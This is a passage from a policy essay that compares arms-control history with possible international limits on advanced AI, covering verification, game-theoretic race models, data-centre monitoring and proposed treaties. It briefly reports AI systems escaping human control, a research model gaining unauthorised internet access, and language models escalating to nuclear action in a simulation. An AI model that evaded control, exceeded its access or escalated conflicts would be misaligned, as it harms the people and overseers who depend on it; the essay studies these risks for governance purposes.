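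| Chemical weapons | Low for nuclear powers, high for Assad | Conventional and nuclear weapons | 1 year to suspicion, 12 to hidden stocks (Syria) | Low | Many | Members mildly, Western powers by bombing | A few deaths to thousands | 29, but not in Syria | Syrian gas attacks |
| Ozone | Small savings for firms | Ready once limits were coming | 5 years, and 1 more to trace | High in the air, low for raw materials | Many | Chinese authorities | About a year's delay in recovery | 37 | Secret CFC-11 production |
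| Spread of nuclear weapons | High for a threatened few | A nuclear ally | Years for secret plants (Iraq) | Low | About 30 | Mainly the United States | One more nuclear power | 56, with exceptions | North Korea's bomb |
| American and Russian nuclear arms | Modest, unless a first strike could succeed | Extra warheads, bombers | Short for silos, long for warheads | High | 2 | The other party | Small beside thousands of warheads | 53 | Russia's banned cruise missile |
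| Warships | High for Japan by 1934 | Cruisers, carriers | Short for ships, years for their weight | High | 5 | Nobody | Small | 15 | Overweight ships |
| Landmines | Low until Russia threatened its neighbours | Other mines, artillery | Months (Ukraine) | High | About 50 | Nobody | Local but long-lasting | 27 | Ukraine's use of mines |

No single column sorts the cases. States could easily tell warships and landmines from civilian goods, for example, and some still left both agreements.

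### Whether verification was necessary or enough

Rivals have often agreed on limits without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe found agreements without cooperative monitoring on eight widely used technologies, including machine guns, explosives and laser weapons. Governments relied on their own intelligence services instead. The 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has no verification provisions either, because American officials expected to spot a violation themselves. A 1966 American report had concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program".

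When a state was strongly tempted to break an agreement, its rivals needed some way to see what it was doing. The biological weapons ban gave them almost no way to do this, and the Soviet Union took advantage of that.

Detecting violations wasn't enough either. Inspectors caught North Korea hiding plutonium work, and it built the bomb anyway. Discovery does little to deter a government that thinks it can endure the response.

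The more a violation would change, the better the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A total ban is simpler to check, but a small violation of it matters more. Ten hidden warheads would turn a country without the bomb into a nuclear power, while they would add less than 1 per cent to New START's limit of 1,550. That small effect is probably one reason the United States and Russia could accept New START for almost six years after inspections stopped.

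Negotiators can make monitoring easier by choosing which step in making a weapon to restrict. Plants that produce bomb material are large, slow and few, but a state could quickly turn that material into a weapon at any of its military bases and pass the work off as tests of ordinary explosives.

Nuclear plants also contain few secrets about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they didn't mention any wider military danger. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

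### Whether a few capable states made restraint easier

Agreements with fewer parties did not consistently last longer in these cases. Two rivals kept their nuclear arms under some treaty limit for 53 years, but the warship limits lasted only about 15 years with five parties, and the ozone treaty has lasted 37 years with 198.

The warship limits broke down because one government no longer accepted its place in them, and a small membership does not prevent that. It would not have helped with the biological weapons convention either, because the worst violator was one of the convention's three depositary governments, and an agreement among only the most capable states would still have included it. Having few members probably helps more with reaching an agreement and seeing who has broken it.

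### Payments, penalties and norms

Side payments worked best with states that had no strong reason to refuse. Money helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty, and Ukraine gave up warheads it could hardly afford to keep. North Korea accepted fuel oil in return for freezing its plutonium programme, but then turned to enriching uranium.

Penalties made more difference where states were more tempted to use the technology. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes because they feared losing American protection. The ozone treaty's trade ban also seems to have worked on South Korea. But penalties failed against Assad, who was fighting for survival, and against North Korea, which had little trade to lose.

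Between equals, the usual penalty for violating an arms agreement is a response in kind. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that the violator can often expect other states to develop the weapon too. This is no threat if the others don't want the weapon, as the Soviet germ programme showed.

Governments may also be reluctant to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is so protective of the arms control process that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. American patience failed with the 1987 missile treaty, but it worked with the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk.

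Norms without payments or penalties have held mainly when states were only modestly tempted to break them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons that scatter debris as examples of restraint without a formal agreement. The anti-satellite example is weak, because China (2007), India (2019) and Russia (2021) have each blown up one of their own satellites.

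Korzekwa argues in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (the new title of the essay on technological temptations) that norms are strongest when enforceable regulation backs them. Governments will still do what almost everybody condemns if they think they can hide it, and Korzekwa's best example is the Soviet biological weapons programme.

The halt in nuclear testing is more impressive because the treaty against testing isn't in force. But a worldwide monitoring network makes compliance unusually easy to verify.

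### Whether states gave up only what they did not want

States may have given up only what they didn't much want, and this may matter more than all these conditions. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this argument about chemical and biological weapons, citing their limited military value.

Like Mechanize's claim of inevitability, this explanation can be made to fit any outcome. Testing it requires evidence of what states wanted that is independent of whether they complied.

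Some of the best evidence of whether states still wanted what they had agreed to limit is what they did with the options an agreement still allowed. The naval powers spent heavily on cruisers when they couldn't build battleships, and the superpowers put more warheads on each missile when they couldn't add launchers. They plainly still wanted more naval and nuclear power. The ban on military bases in Antarctica led to no comparable rush into what it still allowed.

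Low temptation explains a large part of the record:

- the absence of military bases in Antarctica
- the American decision to give up germ weapons
- the destruction of American and Russian chemical stocks
- most countries' support for the landmine ban.

It also explains American support for the ozone treaty, since the United States expected to gain even from acting alone.

South Korea and Taiwan both started nuclear weapons programmes and stopped because a much stronger ally pressed them. Their cases are evidence of what a great power can do to states that depend on it.

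That leaves three cases in which rivals gave up something they wanted although no higher authority could force them to. The naval powers scrapped battleships they had partly built. Argentina and Brazil opened their secretly built enrichment plants to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide missile defences for 30 years, although both had been developing them.

Each of the three cases has a weakness. The naval powers were short of money, and American pressure had already made the South American programmes costlier. The United States soon closed its one permitted missile defence site, so it may not have valued the defences much. All three still look like real restraint, but the table suggests there are many more such cases.

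Temptation isn't fixed, however, and restraint can reduce it, as the limits on CFCs did by making substitutes worth developing.

Korzekwa adds that keeping a technology out of use also keeps it expensive. Costs usually fall by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20 per cent, five doublings cut the cost by about two-thirds. Nuclear power seems to have followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to slow construction. States that hold back early may therefore have less to give up later.

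### What larger collections of cases add

Maas has rated the strength of restraint in about 160 candidate cases, but calls the ratings subjective and says many of the cases need much more analysis. The candidates include Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and radioactive "death dust", a weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned.

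Some of the candidates may never have involved real restraint. Early electric car batteries stored very little energy for their weight, which was reason enough to prefer petrol, though Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog, attributes the cars' decline to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and to drivers' wish to go touring. The United States abandoned a plan to keep half a billion copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Maas accepts that cost or redundancy was sometimes the reason. He also thinks the list may be too short, because it can include only projects that left a public record.

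AI Impacts applies its stricter test, which leaves out restraint from self-interest. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that its researchers have investigated:

- geoengineering
- nuclear power, where the value forgone was $1 billion to $10 billion a year
- vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion during the covid pandemic.

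CFCs, landmines and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons appear only on a list of plausible cases that nobody there has investigated. None of the three investigated cases involves an arms race. Korzekwa's doubt about who was really tempted by geoengineering also applies to the vaccine trials, since Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling vaccines sooner.

The largest statistical study, a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is titled *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. About 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results.

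A study co-written by Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. It found no measurable effect for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or maritime issues. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. Treaties also tended to do better when fewer countries had negotiated them. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, draws lessons for governments from the study.

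The result on enforcement fits the ozone treaty's trade ban and the American pressure behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The result on oversight is a reason not to rely on inspectors alone, but it may also arise because negotiators ask for oversight mainly when they expect cheating. Suppose inspections cut cheating among distrustful states from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, while friendly states without inspections cheat 10 per cent of the time. Inspected treaties would then have twice the cheating rate of the others, even though inspections had halved cheating among the distrustful states.

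The review has other limits as a guide to rivals. It covers only treaties among three or more countries, which excludes the agreements between the United States and Russia. Poirier and Hoffman also say that many treaties may lack rigorous studies, so the absence of a measured effect doesn't prove that a treaty failed. It is also hard to compare members with non-members when nearly every country has joined, as with the ozone treaties.

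People who study particular weapons treaties can reach a more favorable conclusion. *Our WMD treaties are working* argues that agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have curbed the spread and use of these weapons, though some agreements have had more impact than others.

### Selection, small numbers and hidden cheating

States generally comply with the treaties they sign, even with little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept this in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* but, like Barrett, think it is misleading because many treaties require little.

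Suppose states sign 60 easy agreements and keep 95 per cent of them, and sign five hard ones and keep 40 per cent. They have kept 59 out of 65, or 91 per cent, but that rate is very weak evidence of whether they would keep the next hard one. Maas sees a bias in the opposite direction, because people remember arms races and failed treaties much better than weapons that nobody built.

Eight cases are also too few to separate the effects of the conditions in the table. Seven of its columns describe possible causes, and even if each had only two values, there would be 128 combinations. The cases are not independent either, since the United States and the Soviet Union shaped most of them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but many of these were between the same two governments and built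 on one another.

Finally, some violations may still be secret. If outsiders have a 5 per cent chance each year of discovering a hidden programme, they have a 49 per cent chance of missing it for 14 years. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence of compliance where cheating is hard to hide. No one has reported a missile base in Antarctica, which is excellent evidence that there isn't one, but a similar lack of reports would be only weak evidence against secret germ programmes.

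### How decentralised the record is

On the four-step scale of central power, most of the cases are near the bottom:

1. Parallel restraint: the American decision to give up germ weapons, the halt in nuclear testing, and whatever restraint the United States and Russia have shown since New START expired.
2. A treaty enforced only by its parties: Antarctica, ozone, warships, landmines, biological weapons, the American and Russian nuclear treaties, the arrangement between Argentina and Brazil, and the chemical weapons ban for most of its members.
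3. Great-power enforcement: much of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the chemical weapons ban in Syria.
4. One world authority: none.

International inspectors don't move a case to the fourth step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of states and can't enforce anything by itself. Iraq after 1991 came closest, because the Security Council imposed inspections on it. But the council could do so only because its most powerful members agreed and Iraq had just lost a war to some of them.

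Great powers did the most enforcing where some states were strongly tempted to defect, many were able to, and a single defection would do lasting harm. The spread of nuclear weapons met all three conditions. Among the agreements that only their members enforced, the biological weapons ban came closest to meeting them, and it failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The treaties between the United States and Russia lasted much longer without an enforcer, but they had only two parties, and neither could gain much from a small violation.

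Since no world authority has ever existed, there is no case to show whether one would have done better.

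## How advanced AI compares with the earlier technologies

An agreement on advanced AI could restrain at least four different things:

- training the largest models, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings called data centres
- automating AI research, so that AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors
- military use, from choosing targets to planning campaigns
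- irreversible handovers of control, such as giving AI systems command of an army in a way that people could never reverse.

The goal of keeping options open directly rules out only irreversible handovers of control. But training and automated research might produce a system that takes control without permission, and military competition might push governments into giving control away. The table gives rough judgements of how each activity scores on features that mattered in the earlier cases.

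| Activity | Gain from defecting | What rivals can see | Distinguishability | Capable states | Harm from one violation | Nearest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the largest models | High, civilian and military | New data centres, but not the work inside | Low by purpose, higher by size | 2 in the lead | None to catastrophic | Plants that make bomb material |
| Automating AI research | High if it greatly speeds progress | Very little | Low | Few | None to catastrophic | Soviet germ research |
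| Military use | High | Some weapons, but not their software | Low | Many | Usually local | Drones, which no agreement limits |
| Irreversible handovers | Faster decisions in war | Very little | Low, since an officer's veto may exist only on paper | Many | Permanent, perhaps worldwide | None |

### Why AI is more tempting than most weapons

A country that gave up germ weapons lost nothing that its hospitals or factories needed. In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Hickey, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that AI is different because the same models both raise productivity and strengthen the armed forces. Electricity similarly transformed industry and gave navies faster ships with better communications.

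Civilian gains make restraint harder to sustain in the repeated game. In the earlier example, restraint was worth 3 a year, a race 1 and undetected cheating 5. Restraint survived a detection lag of six years. Suppose AI also brings civilian gains of 1 a year to any state that builds it. A race is then worth 2 and cheating 6, so restraint survives a lag of only two years. If the civilian gains are greater than 2, both rivals would rather race than hold back together, and even instant detection wouldn't help.

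A lasting military lead would be worse still, since patience can't sustain restraint against one. Nobody knows whether AI would provide such a lead.

Negotiators can reduce the temptation by keeping restrictions narrow. A limit on training larger models would still let companies use existing models and find new uses for them. A ban on irreversible handovers would cost the civilian economy almost nothing.

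### Whether the race can have a winner

If nobody can control the system at the end of the race, the winner gains nothing, and rivals share an interest in stopping. Grace illustrates this with a simple game. Building the system costs a state 1, and a state that builds it alone takes 10 from its rival. But if anyone builds it, there is some chance that it destroys everything, which costs each side 10. Grace works out the game for no risk, a 50 per cent risk and certain disaster. For any risk p, a state's expected payoffs are:

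| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State builds | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |
| State holds back | 0 | −10 |

If the risk is below 45 per cent, a state does better by building, whether or not its rival does. Above 90 per cent, it does better by holding back either way. In between, it wants to do the same as its rival, so two states will both hold back if they trust each other and both build if they don't.

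Grace made up these numbers and points out that human extinction is a much larger loss relative to the cost of building. If each side would lose 100 instead of 10 in a disaster, the lower threshold, above which mutual restraint is possible, falls from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent. The upper threshold, above which a state would stop alone, stays at 90 per cent, because a state whose rival is already building faces the disaster either way.

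A state may prefer to stay out of the race if a second builder adds to the danger, for example because both sides then cut corners on safety. If the risk is 30 per cent with one builder and more than 36 per cent with two, a state would rather let its rival build alone than build as well.

Leaders act on the risk they believe in. Suppose that disaster means a loss of 100, that a second builder adds no danger, and that one government puts the risk at 5 per cent while the other puts it at 60 per cent. The optimistic government builds, and the pessimistic one then builds too, although it thinks the result will probably be disaster. In 2022 Grace reported that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. With a threshold of about 8 per cent, two governments could both accept this estimate and still disagree about whether to race.

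Grace also describes the usual reply, that racing makes sense if the rival will build the system anyway and would use it worse, as long as there is any hope of survival. To test this, Grace built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half the benefit of each side's safety work also goes to the other. In one version, an unsafe system has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. The state's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first, because this gets the rival halfway to a safe system. Grace admits that the models are flawed and claims only that it is far from obvious whether a state should speed up.

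The argument applies only to systems that might escape control. Obedient drones, or a model that reliably finds weaknesses in a rival's networks, would help whoever had them. Rivals therefore have little shared interest in stopping most military uses. That interest would also shrink if researchers learned to control the most powerful systems, because one side could then win the race.

### What rivals can see

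Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can photograph their rows of cooling towers, backup generators and electrical substations. The centres usually take 18 to 30 months to complete, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company xAI had permits for 15.

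A Chinese example shows that a rival might get about 20 months' warning of a new AI data centre. *Huawei Horinger*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, dates the clearing of land for a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia to October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025. Coloured blurs on satellite images showed that its cooling fans were turning.

Satellite images don't show the chips, so analysts infer what a site holds from its cooling equipment and from Huawei's sales. Their best estimate for Horinger is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used American chip, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The Federation of American Scientists adds that smaller data centres can occupy ordinary buildings, and that even a huge one may be hard to find unless analysts know where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns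 that developers can also spread training over many small sites.

The 20 months of warning apply only to new buildings. If a treaty let states keep large data centres for permitted work, a government could switch one to forbidden training by loading different software. Its breakout time would then depend on how long the training took. The Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk posed the same problem because it could start making anthrax on short notice.

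Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside an AI programme. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who has it. A researcher can memorise a new algorithm and take it elsewhere. Automated research might be even harder to discover, because it would involve fewer people and so fewer potential defectors. The West learned the scale of the Soviet germ programme from a defector.

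Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure, such as the neutrons that distinguished banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones under the 1987 treaty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that there is no equivalent test for dangerous behaviour in AI. Researchers are trying to interpret models' internal calculations, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

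### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used. Hickey applies their two measures to AI and finds that civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart at every stage:

- The chips that run a climate model can also run simulations for military planners.
- A model that helps doctors make diagnoses can, with some changes, help medics decide whom to treat first on a battlefield.
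- A system that plans deliveries for a shop can plan them for an army.

AI is also spreading through most of the economy, so inspectors would come across many secrets unrelated to the inspection. The Horinger site probably serves a wide range of customers, and an inspector who examined its computers might see the private data of any of them.

By these measures, most of AI belongs in the "dead zone" with cyber weapons and drones. But distinguishability depends on what a treaty forbids. Hickey considers computing power the most promising thing to limit before a model exists. A rule against training runs above a certain size wouldn't require anyone to know their purpose, just as the 1963 test ban covered every nuclear explosion in the air, whether military or civilian. Such a rule would also forbid large training runs for medicine or science, so states would still give up civilian benefits.

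A ban on irreversible handovers has the opposite problem. States would give up little of value, but inspectors would have to judge whether officers could really overrule a machine, and a government could stage a convincing demonstration that they could.

### How many states could break an agreement

Few states can compete to train the largest models. Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and that only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed it. The world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. The world's largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger is about two years behind.

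The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. An agreement on the very largest models might therefore need only the United States and China at first, much as the missile treaties needed only two parties. But the gap could also make agreement harder, because China might see a freeze as a way to keep it permanently behind. The Soviet Union saw the American proposal on multiple warheads that way in 1970.

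Once somebody has trained a model, many more actors can use it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after.

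These figures cover the cost of running models, not of training them, and tests are an imperfect guide to useful work. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given level of performance, but only about 5-fold a year two years later. Even so, a limit on who may use an ability would become much harder to enforce within a few years.

Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in Congress reported that American companies were widely adopting Chinese models released this way. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the companies the chairmen examined, including Airbnb and DoorDash, used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory.

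The chairmen's report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also describes a more dangerous ability, that of building complete cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer found that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could do this about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars.

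The chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, so they had reason to stress the danger. But no one disputes that people can copy published weights without limit. Restraint by one American company apparently gained about five months. That may have been enough time to fix some vulnerable software, but states have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades.

### When a little cheating is bearable

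Some harms from AI, such as automated propaganda and job losses, build up gradually, as damage to the ozone layer does. If most countries limited the uses of AI that cause them and a few did not, the world would still avoid much of the harm.

Cyberattacks are harder to classify. Each attacker adds to the damage, as each emitter adds to ozone depletion, but a single developer can equip all the attackers by publishing one model. If five developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of refraining in any year, the chance that all five would refrain is 59 per cent for one year and 35 per cent for two.

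An AI system that escaped human control and could overpower its opponents would be a pure weakest-link problem. A model that let small groups make a contagious weapon would be close to one. The ozone treaty survived five years of secret CFC-11 production, and the world has lived with North Korea's bomb for 20 years, but the world might not survive a single lapse with either kind of AI.

Military AI could cause either kind of harm. A drone that misidentifies a truck does local damage, while an AI system that commands nuclear forces could start a war by itself. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All of them escalated conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old and the setting was imaginary, so the result is weak evidence of how a current system would behave in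 command. But even rare failures would matter, because a single state's mistake could start a nuclear war.

### Whether diplomacy can keep up

Scientists predicted the damage to the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed a treaty 13 years later. AI is changing much faster than the ozone layer did. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table shows how much that record would grow, at the same rate, in the time some earlier negotiations took.

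| Agreement | From proposal to signature | Growth in the largest data centre over the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Warship limits | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| Landmine ban | 14 months | 4 times |
| Antarctic Treaty | 19 months | 7 times |
| Limits on missile defences | 5 years and 4 months | About 560 times |

Growth is unlikely to continue at this rate for five years. A one-gigawatt data centre already uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*. But even a quick negotiation could produce limits that no longer fit the technology by the time they are agreed, which is one of Fujimoto and Benz's main worries.

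The 1922 warship treaty shows that governments can move very fast when all of them want to stop spending. Its negotiators could expect battleships to change little in five years. AI changes faster, so an agreement on it would probably become outdated unless its members could adjust the limits by a vote, as they can under the ozone treaty.

### Where the nuclear comparison helps and misleads

Many proposals for AI borrow from the control of nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons, in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, and found that critics raise several differences:

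- Nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy.
- Governments built the first bombs, while private companies lead in AI.
- Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is much harder to monitor.
- Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, and no event has produced similar agreement about the dangers of AI.

Chips are often compared with uranium because both are physical, hard to make and necessary for the most powerful systems. Hatz reports two limits to this comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and uranium has no equivalent of publishing a model's weights. Controls on chips can slow the training of new models but do much less to limit the spread of existing ones.

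Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because people can learn from the differences. It can also help them avoid repeating plans that have already failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. One study in the review concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that the leading AI powers don't yet have a similar shared understanding. Another describes how Soviet spies stole secrets from the American bomb project, and argues that developers shouldn't count on a long lead in which to make their systems safe.

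The review is biased because it includes only works that try to draw lessons from nuclear history, and people who think the comparison is useless seldom write such works. Hatz also notes that AI is developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

The table at the start suggests different comparisons for different stages of AI development. Training the largest models is much like making nuclear bomb material, since both need large, expensive facilities that only a few states can build. A finished model is more like a germ, because anyone who has one copy can make more. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could check its uranium against years of production records. A government that deleted a dangerous model would have no comparable way to prove that it hadn't kept a copy.

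## Proposed AI agreements and the central power each would need

Because a government can't prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, most proposals for restraint try to stop anyone from training one. The proposals differ mainly in who would prevent the training. The table places them on the four-step scale of central power.

| Proposal | Step | What it limits | Who checks | Who punishes | How a party leaves | Who gains power |
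|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pause by one developer or state | 1 | Whatever it chooses | Mostly itself | Nobody | At any time | Nobody |
| Threats to sabotage rivals | 1 between equals, 3 against weaker states | Projects that look decisive | Spies and satellites | The threatened rival | There is nothing to leave | States able to attack |
| A verified treaty | 2 between the United States and China, 3 for other states | Training, chips and some research | Inspectors and intelligence services | Members, with air strikes as a last resort | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its chips | Washington and Beijing, and governments over researchers |
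| A single world project | 4 | All other advanced development | The project's own organisation | Its members | Unclear | Whoever controls the project |

### Companies that pause by themselves

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

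A leading company can evidently stop quickly when it wants to, but these pauses are weak evidence about longer restraint because they were short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An eleven-day pause would use up little of that lead, though an American competitor could be much closer behind.

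Anthropic, another leading American developer, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. A promise to pause alone is hard to keep because, as in Grace's simple game, a company can sincerely want a general pause and still refuse to pause first.

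Pauses of this kind give nobody new power over anyone else. The company's executives decide when to stop and when it is safe to start again.

### What governments have agreed so far

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors may make the companies more careful, but these measures don't limit what anyone trains or bind other countries.

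During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

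After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is much broader than Biden and Xi's understanding about nuclear weapons, and it comes closer than any other official step to ruling out an irreversible handover of an army to AI. But a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it, and neither government can easily see what happens in the other's command posts.

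Scher and colleagues list a hotline and a joint declaration by the two leaders among the first steps towards a treaty, so the talks could lead to more. Trump doesn't seem to want that. He told the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). New American limits on AI chips are also straining relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

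Talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision, include many more countries. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text. Governments haven't decided whether it will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks require consensus, a rule that Canada's foreign minister bypassed to get a strong ban on landmines.

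### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals can restrain one another without a treaty, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state saw a rival trying to build an AI system that would give it lasting dominance, it would disable the project. It might start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Since each side would expect this, neither should try to build such a system.

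The three think states are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it less dangerous by agreeing on which responses would follow which provocations, and by building data centres far from cities. The milder attacks have a precedent in the Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010.

The threat works only if the attacker notices the project before it succeeds, and states can see a rival's data centres much more easily than the research inside them. Waiting for proof may take too long, so a government may have to act on suspicion, and it will then often be wrong. Suppose it would lose 100 units if the rival's project succeeded and 20 in the fighting after an attack. If it is sure that the attack would work, it should attack whenever it puts the project's chance of success above 20 per cent.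 At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit a project that was going to fail anyway.

The attack might also achieve little. Bombs destroy chips, but not every copy of a model or what the researchers know. An attack can leave other governments knowing less than before, as happened in Iran. A state that expects an attack has good reason to hide and protect its data centres, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

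The most serious objection is that bombing a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. The United States held back from bombing North Korea even before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, so a threat to bomb a data centre in China may not be believable. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable, but sabotage may only delay the project.

Such threats need no new institution, but they favour states that can carry them out. The United States could stop a project in a weaker country that has no way to stop an American one. At home, a few leaders and intelligence officials would decide in secret whether a foreign laboratory had gone too far.

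### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025 they published a full draft of a treaty to prevent its development until researchers know how to build it safely. They think that could take decades.

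The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing after seeing the code and data.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.

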